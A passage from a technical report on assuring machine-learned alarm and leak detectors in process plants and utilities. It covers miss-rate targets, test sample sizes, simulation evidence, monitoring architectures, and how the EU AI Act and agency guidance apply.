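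At level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes. At the other levels, a Class II model needs extra requirements, and a Class III model has no accepted route. The example scheme also allows a model to keep learning after it goes into use only at level D.

An early-warning detector in front of a conventional shutdown system seems to belong at level C, which ISO and IEC describe as including models whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. But if a plant credits the detector's alarm with a tenfold reduction in risk, losing the alarm could push the accident frequency over its limit. The plant should then require stronger evidence than level C might suggest.

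TR 5469 offers only guidance. Its planned successor is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a three-part technical specification numbered TS 22440. Part 1 will add requirements for engineers to use with existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from DIN, the German standards body. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 examples of application. The proposal for Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, also includes security threats that could affect safety. The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC prepared TR 5469, but is writing the new series with IEC's functional safety specialists.

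The status of the three parts in December 2026 is uncertain. Part 3 was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a new project on 6 May 2024 and also registered Part 2 as a new project, but the public entries show no later stage for either. None of the entries shows a published edition, so a plant should confirm that a part has been published before writing it into a contract.

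### From accident frequency to a required miss rate

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) turns an aviation safety target into a requirement on a model, using the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The system's warning may fail at most once in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety assessment had used a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine, to give the sign detector a share of that limit. Adjusting this share for flight length and the number of signs per flight meant that the detector could miss at most 2 signs in 10,000.

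The detector examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and confirms a sign if it finds one in at least six of them. It therefore misses the sign only if it fails on seven or more. If each image fails independently with probability p, the chance of this is

$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

The result reaches 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai set the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which lowers the result to about 0.5 in 10,000.

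Successive images of one sign are not independent. Pai accepts the assumption of independence for setting requirements but not for verifying that a detector meets them. If mud made 1 sign in 1,000 unrecognisable in all 12 images, the miss rate per image would rise only from 10% to 10.1%, which tests on single images would hardly reveal. But the detector would then miss about 10.5 signs in 10,000, five times the limit. Pai also leaves false detections for later work, although a rule that confirms signs more readily would produce more of them.

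A plant can follow the same steps. For one hazard, let F be the tolerable accident frequency, f the number of demands a year, and Q the probability that the other protection layers fail. The function that contains the detector may then fail with a probability of at most

$$\text{PFD} = \frac{F}{f \times Q}$$

The sensors, logic, operator or valve use up part of this allowance. If they fail with probability h, independently of the detector, its miss rate m must satisfy

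$$m \leq 1 - \frac{1-\text{PFD}}{1-h}$$

The next table applies this to the earlier hazard, which has one demand every ten years and a limit of one accident in 10,000 years. Half of each allowance goes to parts other than the detector.

| Role of the learned detector | Other layers fail | Function may fail | Highest miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises an alarm, with a conventional shutdown system behind it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 5% |
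| Triggers the shutdown, with a conventional alarm in front of it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.5% |
| Triggers the shutdown, with no other layer | Always | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% |

For the same hazard, a model must be a hundred times more reliable in the last role than in the first. The last role would also require SIL 2, which Japan's ministries do not allow for a learned component. If several initiating events can cause the same accident, the plant must first divide the accident's tolerable frequency among them.

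### How many events a test needs

The formula used earlier to set a threshold from held-back faults also gives the number of independent events a finished detector must catch, without a miss, to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below a limit. The table also gives the number needed if the test allows one miss. The last column assumes that all the events are real demands at one plant, occurring once every ten years.

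| Miss rate to rule out | Events needed with no misses | Events needed with one miss | Years for one plant, no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 | 290 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 2,990 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 4,742 | 29,950 |

The three roles in the earlier table would need 59, 598 and 5,990 events. Testers must choose the threshold before the test, and it must keep false alarms within the plant's budget, because a detector that always raised an alarm would pass any of these tests.

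A test that allows no misses also rejects many good detectors. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 events. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A supplier therefore needs either a detector far better than the limit or a longer test that permits a few misses. The plant must fix the number of events and permitted misses in advance, because otherwise the supplier could keep adding events until the result looked good.

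Pai arrived at a much larger number, 26,393 samples. His calculation limits the gap between the measured error rate and the true one, using

$$n \geq \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

where ε is the largest acceptable gap and δ is the chance of exceeding it. He chose a gap of 0.012 and a chance of 1 in 1,000. The formula holds whatever the true error rate is, which makes it pessimistic, and Pai suggests that other methods could reduce the number. A plant that only needs to show that the miss rate is below a limit can use the smaller numbers in the table.

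After retraining, the count of test events starts again from zero. Adelard notes that test results apply only to the version tested, because new training data can change a model's behaviour unpredictably. Recorded events make the test easy to repeat, but a pass is weaker evidence if it follows repeated attempts. Suppose a supplier tries ten versions, each with a true miss rate of 1% and so about a 5% chance of passing the 299-event test. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one pass would be about 40%. The plant should therefore keep some events that the supplier never sees, and ask how many versions the supplier tried.

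### A thousand windows from five faults

Learned detectors usually score short windows of data, so a few long faults can provide thousands of test cases. But windows from the same fault share the same cause, equipment and operating conditions. If the model recognises one of them, it will probably recognise the next. A standard approximation for the number of independent cases is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (w-1)\rho}$$

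where N is the number of windows, w is the number from each fault, and ρ is the correlation between results within a fault. Take 1,000 windows from five faults, or 200 from each. If ρ is 1, they are worth five independent cases. If it is 0.5, they are worth ten, and even at 0.1 they are worth only 48.

Engineers seldom know ρ, so they should count faults rather than windows. Catching all five faults gives 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below 45%. Treating the 1,000 windows as independent would lower that limit to 0.3%. In the bearing test by Wang and colleagues, all the faulty windows came from a single fault, and detecting one fault rules out only miss rates above 95% at the same confidence level.

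Separate faults can still be too similar to test a detector well. Thirty leaks from the same valve, for example, show little about whether the detector would catch a leak from a corroded pipe. ISO/IEC TR 5469 calls for test data on every hazardous situation in the hazard analysis, with reasonable variations of each. It also calls for enough data in total and for results that stay stable when an input changes slightly.

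As with the smoke-only images, a good overall result can hide a high miss rate for one type of event. Suppose 10% of leaks begin during start-up. A test of 299 leaks with the same mix would contain about 30 of them. Catching all 299 supports a miss rate below 1% overall, but only below about 10% for start-up leaks. If start-up leaks are the most dangerous, the plant needs more of them in the test. ISO and IEC similarly suggest including rare, high-impact events in proportion to their risk. The plant must then calculate the miss rate for each type separately and weight the results by how often each type occurs in service to get the overall rate.

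### What simulated faults and past service can add

A simulator can produce 3,000 leaks in an afternoon, including ones too dangerous to stage. It also records exactly when each leak began, which avoids the labelling problems seen in the water testbed. Engineers can also simulate combinations of faults that a plant might never record, such as a leak during start-up while a sensor is drifting.

ISO and IEC expect engineers to check a simulator before relying on it. The simulator must suit the purpose of the test, be able to reveal the relevant faults, calculate correctly, and reproduce real data accurately enough. Some physical tests are still needed to check the simulation and to find problems nobody thought to simulate. In a plant, engineers could release a small, controlled flow through a drain valve and compare the readings and the detector's scores with those from a simulated leak of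 the same size.

The number of simulated events does not reduce the uncertainty about what the simulator leaves out. If u is the share of real events that the simulator cannot represent, and the detector might miss all of those, the miss rate could be as high as

$$(1-u)\,m_{\text{sim}} + u$$

where m_sim is the limit from the simulated test. With 3,000 simulated leaks and no misses, m_sim is 0.1%. If 5% of real leaks are unlike anything in the simulator, the limit for real leaks is 5.1%, and another million simulated leaks would not bring it below 5%. The gap between simulated and real events in the US water utility test shows that this concern is realistic.

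Evidence from past service avoids this problem but accumulates slowly. Fifty plants that each have one demand every ten years would take about six years to record 29 demands and about 60 years to record 299. Their records could be combined only if the plants ran the same version of the model under similar conditions. Years without a fault provide plenty of evidence about false alarms but none about misses.

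The plants also need to count every demand, including those that something other than the detector caught. If a detector misses an overfill and the shutdown system stops it, there is no accident, and staff may never record the miss. Staff should therefore check whether the detector raised an alarm in time whenever a shutdown system activates. Minor upsets can count too if they develop in the same way as serious ones, but a detector that catches large, obvious upsets may still miss a slow leak.

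Together, these sources can make a modest claim credible. Thirty varied real events without a miss could support a claim that the miss rate is below 10%, and simulations could reveal weaknesses in situations the real events did not cover. A claimed miss rate of 0.1% would depend almost entirely on the simulator.

### The dispute over safety functions

Engineers disagree about whether a learned model should be allowed to perform a safety function or only advise alongside a conventional system that does. Adelard considers it very unlikely that anyone can build enough confidence in a model's own behaviour, because the model lacks a specification and it is difficult to draw conclusions from its test results. If a conventional level alarm works at 19.8 and 19.9 metres, engineers can reasonably expect it to work in between. A model's output may change abruptly between two similar inputs, so passing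 tests on both does not establish how it will respond to an input between them. Adelard therefore bases the safety case mainly on the system around the model.

The random test in the previous calculations partly answers this objection. If the test events are a representative sample of future ones, the limit on the miss rate holds however erratic the model is, and nobody has to know how it behaves between test cases. But the limit depends on having such a sample, and plants cannot collect enough real events to demonstrate the miss rates required of most safety functions.

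The best argument for allowing a learned safety function is that it may reduce hazards that conventional methods handle badly. Adelard accepts that a plant might justify a model that sometimes causes a hazard if the model prevents greater ones and the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Without the model, people remain exposed to accidents it might have prevented. TR 5469 also leaves a route for using Class II models at level A1. Pai's method assigns a learned component a numerical share of a safety target, although in his example the pilot remains the main safeguard and a failure would have only minor effects.

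If a reactor runs away once in 100 years in a way that no fixed limit detects early enough, a learned detector that triggers a shutdown but misses 20% of these events would reduce the accidents to one in 500 years. That miss rate is too high for SIL 1, but the detector would still make the plant much safer.

However, the comparison must include accidents that the model causes. Suppose the model also triggers two needless shutdowns a year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an equally serious accident. The total is then one accident in 250 years, which is still an improvement. If the chance is 1 in 200, needless shutdowns alone cause one accident every 100 years, and the plant is less safe than without the model.

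Installing a safety function is a separate decision from taking credit for it, which means assuming in the risk calculation that it will work. Separating the two resolves much of the disagreement. The reactor example is a strong reason to install the model as an extra layer, provided that needless shutdowns do little harm. It does not justify removing a conventional safeguard or taking credit for the model. A plant can let the model act but take no credit for it until enough events have accumulated to show a low miss rate.

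That compromise fails when the plant cannot meet its risk target without credit for the model. Supporters can then argue that a benefit backed by incomplete evidence is better than none, while opponents can reply that the plant should change the process, reduce the amount of dangerous material, or not run. The opponents have the better case for a new plant, because its designers still have those choices. For an existing plant that will keep running anyway, adding the model may be the safest practical option, but the evidence would not justify calling it a SIL-rated function.

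### A monitor around the model

Adelard proposes surrounding a model with simpler checks that can detect problems and bring the system to a safe state. Its report describes three kinds of monitor.

| Monitor | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether the inputs and surroundings are within the range the model was designed for | The range is hard to define for many sensors at once |
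| Health | Signs inside the model that it is uncertain | The check depends on the model it is supposed to monitor |
| Behaviour | Whether the model's outputs stay within limits known to be safe | Tight limits remove much of the model's benefit |

Engineers have to define three sets of conditions for these monitors. The safe region contains the conditions in which the system cannot cause harm. The effective region contains those in which tests have shown that the model works. The operational envelope, which covers normal running, should lie inside both. If a disturbance takes the plant outside the envelope but it remains inside both regions, the system may recover by itself. If the plant leaves either region, a monitor should intervene, usually by stopping safely or handing over to a person, because no conventional program can do the model's job.

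An environment monitor resembles the range check in the ENEOS example from Japan. For a refinery detector, it might check that the plant is making a product included in the training data. Automatic methods for spotting unfamiliar data are still at the research stage, and Adelard advises against relying heavily on them. It also warns against treating a model's confidence score as a probability in a reliability calculation.

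A behaviour monitor that looks only at the model's output can block a dangerous command, such as opening a valve too far, but after a miss neither the monitor nor an operator has any output to check. To catch a miss, the monitor has to measure the plant itself. On the fuel tank, a conventional switch at 19.92 metres does this, and it closes the valve whether or not the learned detector has registered the rising level.

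This arrangement makes the safety claim much easier to support. If the conventional switch and valve fail 1 time in 100, the plant can claim that figure without any evidence about the model. Proof tests can check the switch, which needs its own sensor, as Buncefield showed. The model's earlier warnings add protection that the claim doesn't depend on. If 29 independent events later support a miss rate below 10%, the plant may be able to claim some further risk reduction for the alarm, after allowing for failures of the alarm's other parts.

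The architecture is weakest for hazards that have no simple measurable limit, which are often why operators want a learned detector. A small underground leak may never change a pressure or flow reading enough to trip a conventional alarm. A plant could add a different kind of sensor, such as a gas sensor or an oil-sensing cable. Without one, the model is the only automatic detector, and any event it misses continues until a person finds it.

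## The EU AI Act and official guidance for utilities

Most technical standards are voluntary for utilities unless a regulator or a contract requires them. The European Union's AI Act is law and places duties on the suppliers and users of some alarm models in water, gas, heating and electricity supply. Those duties did not yet apply in December 2026, and it is still unclear which models they will cover. Security agencies in seven countries have also issued advice, which utilities do not have to follow.

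### When an alarm model is a safety component

The Act's main technical duties apply only to "high-risk" AI. Annex III lists uses that qualify, including AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity (European Union, 2024). Refineries, chemical plants and oil pipelines are not on the list, so Annex III would not cover an overfill detector at Buncefield or a leak detector on Line 6B. Such a detector could still be high-risk if it were a safety component of a product that EU law requires an outside body to assess.

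Recital 55, an explanatory passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes these safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to run. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres. The failure of a pressure alarm, unlike that of a pump, does not stop the water, but a burst main may go unnoticed.

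The definition changed in July 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. The provider, usually the supplier, determines that purpose. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of matters such as user assistance, efficiency or convenience do not qualify. But any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety qualifies whatever its purpose. This rule matters most for missed alarms, because a supplier can sell a detector as an efficiency tool to operators who then depend on its warnings.

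In May 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a draft interpretation of these rules, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the target for adoption, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The draft predates the July amendment, so the final text may differ.

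*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, says that for a model to be high-risk under this heading, the draft also requires the utility using it to be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same pressure monitor could therefore be high-risk at one water company and exempt at another, even if a missed alarm would do equal harm at both. Utilities need not tell suppliers about their designation and can instead ask for a compliant model in their procurement documents.

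### A pressure monitor, a maintenance predictor and an alarm filter

The water-pressure monitor is the easiest to classify because the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of draft examples, lists an AI pressure sensor in a water-pressure monitoring system as high-risk. However, the same page exempts patrol robots in heating plants because they can only detect problems, which is also true of a pressure sensor.

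A maintenance predictor is usually exempt. The Commission's example is a tool that analyses gas pipeline data to predict maintenance needs, does not directly control safety functions, and leaves existing safety systems working independently. However, McCann FitzGerald's list of the draft's six safety functions includes detecting maintenance needs that could directly compromise the infrastructure if ignored. A model that schedules routine valve servicing would probably be exempt, but one that replaces inspections of a corroding gas pipe might not be, because nobody else would check whether the pipe wall had become too thin.

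The Commission gives no example of a filter that hides alarms, but the better reading is that such a filter is high-risk if it can hide an alarm that protects people. The July amendment covers systems whose failure would endanger people, and people could be hurt if a filter hid a high-pressure alarm on a gas main. The draft's safety functions also include controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function, which fairly describes a filter that decides whether an alarm reaches the operator. A supplier could call the filter user assistance, which would normally exempt it. The case for exemption is much stronger if safety alarms bypass the filter, as recommended earlier for nuclear and chemical plants.

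The European Commission's draft is least consistent on electricity grids. It lists a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdowns, but as exempt if it detects them for a human operator to check. Many products would fit both descriptions.

Another of the Commission's exempt examples is a system that warns a grid control centre of coming outages. One reason the Commission gives is that a wrong warning would not create an outage. This reason applies only to false alarms. If the system missed a developing outage, operators who relied on it could lose the time they needed to switch loads. By contrast, the Commission classes a model that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk because its failure could leave a coming collapse undetected. The same reasoning would make the outage detector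 high-risk if operators depended on it.

### Duties without a number

Several of the Act's duties for high-risk systems affect how a supplier and a utility deal with misses.

| Duty | What the Act requires | Effect on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The provider identifies and reduces foreseeable risks, and tests against measures and probability thresholds set in advance | The provider can include a highest acceptable miss rate |
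| Accuracy | The provider achieves an "appropriate" level and declares it in the instructions | The utility sees a figure, but it may not be the miss rate |
| Human oversight | Staff can understand the system's limits, avoid over-reliance and override it | Staff can override a false alarm, but a miss gives them nothing to override |
| Logging | The system records events automatically | Engineers can check its output after an event it missed |
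| Monitoring after sale | The provider collects and analyses data on performance in use | The provider learns of misses only if utilities report them |

None of these duties sets a numerical limit on misses. A supplier might declare overall accuracy, which can hide a high miss rate. A utility should therefore ask for the miss rate at a stated limit on false alarms, and for the number of separate events used to measure it.

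Technical standards could define "appropriate" more precisely. Under the Act, authorities presume that a system complies if it follows the relevant harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management. The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring after sale, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The template would need to include events that the model failed to flag to be useful for alarms.

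### The dates now in force

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in the amendment that took effect on 27 July.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including utility supply |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for safety components of regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

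Machinery now follows a separate path. The Commission must write comparable AI requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Other high-risk systems in use before the duties begin stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that sells the first unit of a gas-leak detector in November 2027 can keep selling the same design for years without meeting the new duties.

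This exemption suits a conventional instrument better than a learned model, which may need retraining when a plant changes. It is unclear whether routine retraining would count as a significant design change. A supplier worried about losing the exemption would have a reason to delay retraining, and the ageing model could miss more events. Utilities can reduce this risk by writing accuracy checks and retraining into the contract.

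### Advice from nine security agencies

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives voluntary advice on using AI in the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate issued it on 3 December 2025 with seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

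The agencies warn that models can drift, for example after a change to a production process. They recommend testing models in simulation before use, validating them continuously, and having operators set safe operating limits that help reveal drift.

The agencies are concerned about both false and missed alarms. False alarms can cause needless downtime, distract operators and lead to further mistakes. Operators who rely too heavily on AI may overlook safety information that the AI has missed, and lose the skill to run equipment by hand. The agencies suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. These checks can catch missed alarms only if staff make them routinely and not just after an alert.

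CISA and its partners also tell operators to learn how many false positives and false negatives to expect, and to compare the false positives with the base rate of real events. They treat misses less carefully in their worked example, a fictional plan to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early, and its measures of success include a 25% cut in downtime. If every failure caused equal downtime and an early warning avoided all of it, a model could meet that target while missing three out of four failures.

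The agencies say that humans remain responsible for functional safety. They advise against letting AI control equipment without a person involved, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Plants should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and should decide in advance what drop in performance would trigger the switch. For a detector, failing to flag a replayed fault should count as such a drop.

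The agencies' firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". That would rule out a language model that decides by itself whether to shut down a reactor, but not one that suggests causes for an operator to check. For AI in general, they say only that it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently.

The agencies expect that software safety thresholds can shift from fixed setpoints to anomaly detection as operators gain experience. This suggestion deserves more caution for an alarm that counts as a protection layer, because it would replace a limit that a technician can test in minutes with a detector whose miss rate may take decades to establish. Operators can avoid this problem by adding anomaly detection while keeping the fixed limit.

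### What nuclear regulators look at

Nuclear regulators give more weight to what happens to the plant if a model fails than to the supplier's description of the model. The British, Canadian and US regulators published joint principles on AI in September 2024, under which the care a system needs depends on the consequences of its failure and how autonomous it is.

For alarms, the consequences are a better guide than the degree of autonomy. A filter that hides alarms has little autonomy, because it moves no valves and leaves every decision to the operator, but hiding the wrong alarm could contribute to a serious accident.

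The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standards guide national regulators, who license reactors and decide what an operator must prove. The standards call for several levels of defence that are as independent of each other as practicable. A learned detector fits this approach most easily as an addition to conventional protection, an arrangement close to the one Adelard proposed in its report for Britain's nuclear regulator.

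### Is the EU's definition too wide or too narrow?

Businesses have objected to the cost of having to comply with the AI Act before the standards exist. The European Union accepted much of this complaint. In the July amendment, lawmakers acknowledged that late standards had made the burden heavier than expected, and that the old definition of a safety component risked covering more systems than the danger justified. They responded with the postponement and the narrower definition. The Commission also resisted pressure to interpret "high-risk" broadly, according to the law firm William Fry's article *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*.

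From a safety engineer's point of view, the draft guidelines may now be too narrow. They exempt the outage detector partly because it is only one of several safeguards and is not essential. The same is true of almost every protection layer. In the earlier single-hazard example, losing the alarm layer made accidents ten times as frequent, even though the plant still had an automatic shutdown.

One argument for a narrow definition is that heavy duties would discourage utilities from installing useful extra warnings. This is a good argument if the detector only adds to existing safeguards, but it fails once the utility removes a conventional alarm, cuts back inspections or counts the detector towards its required risk reduction.

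The supplier may never hear of such a change, a problem the Act partly addresses. A utility that changes the purpose of an exempt model so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original supplier must then share documents and known weaknesses, unless it had clearly ruled out that use. A utility should therefore check whether it would become legally responsible for a maintenance predictor before removing an alarm that the predictor seems to cover.
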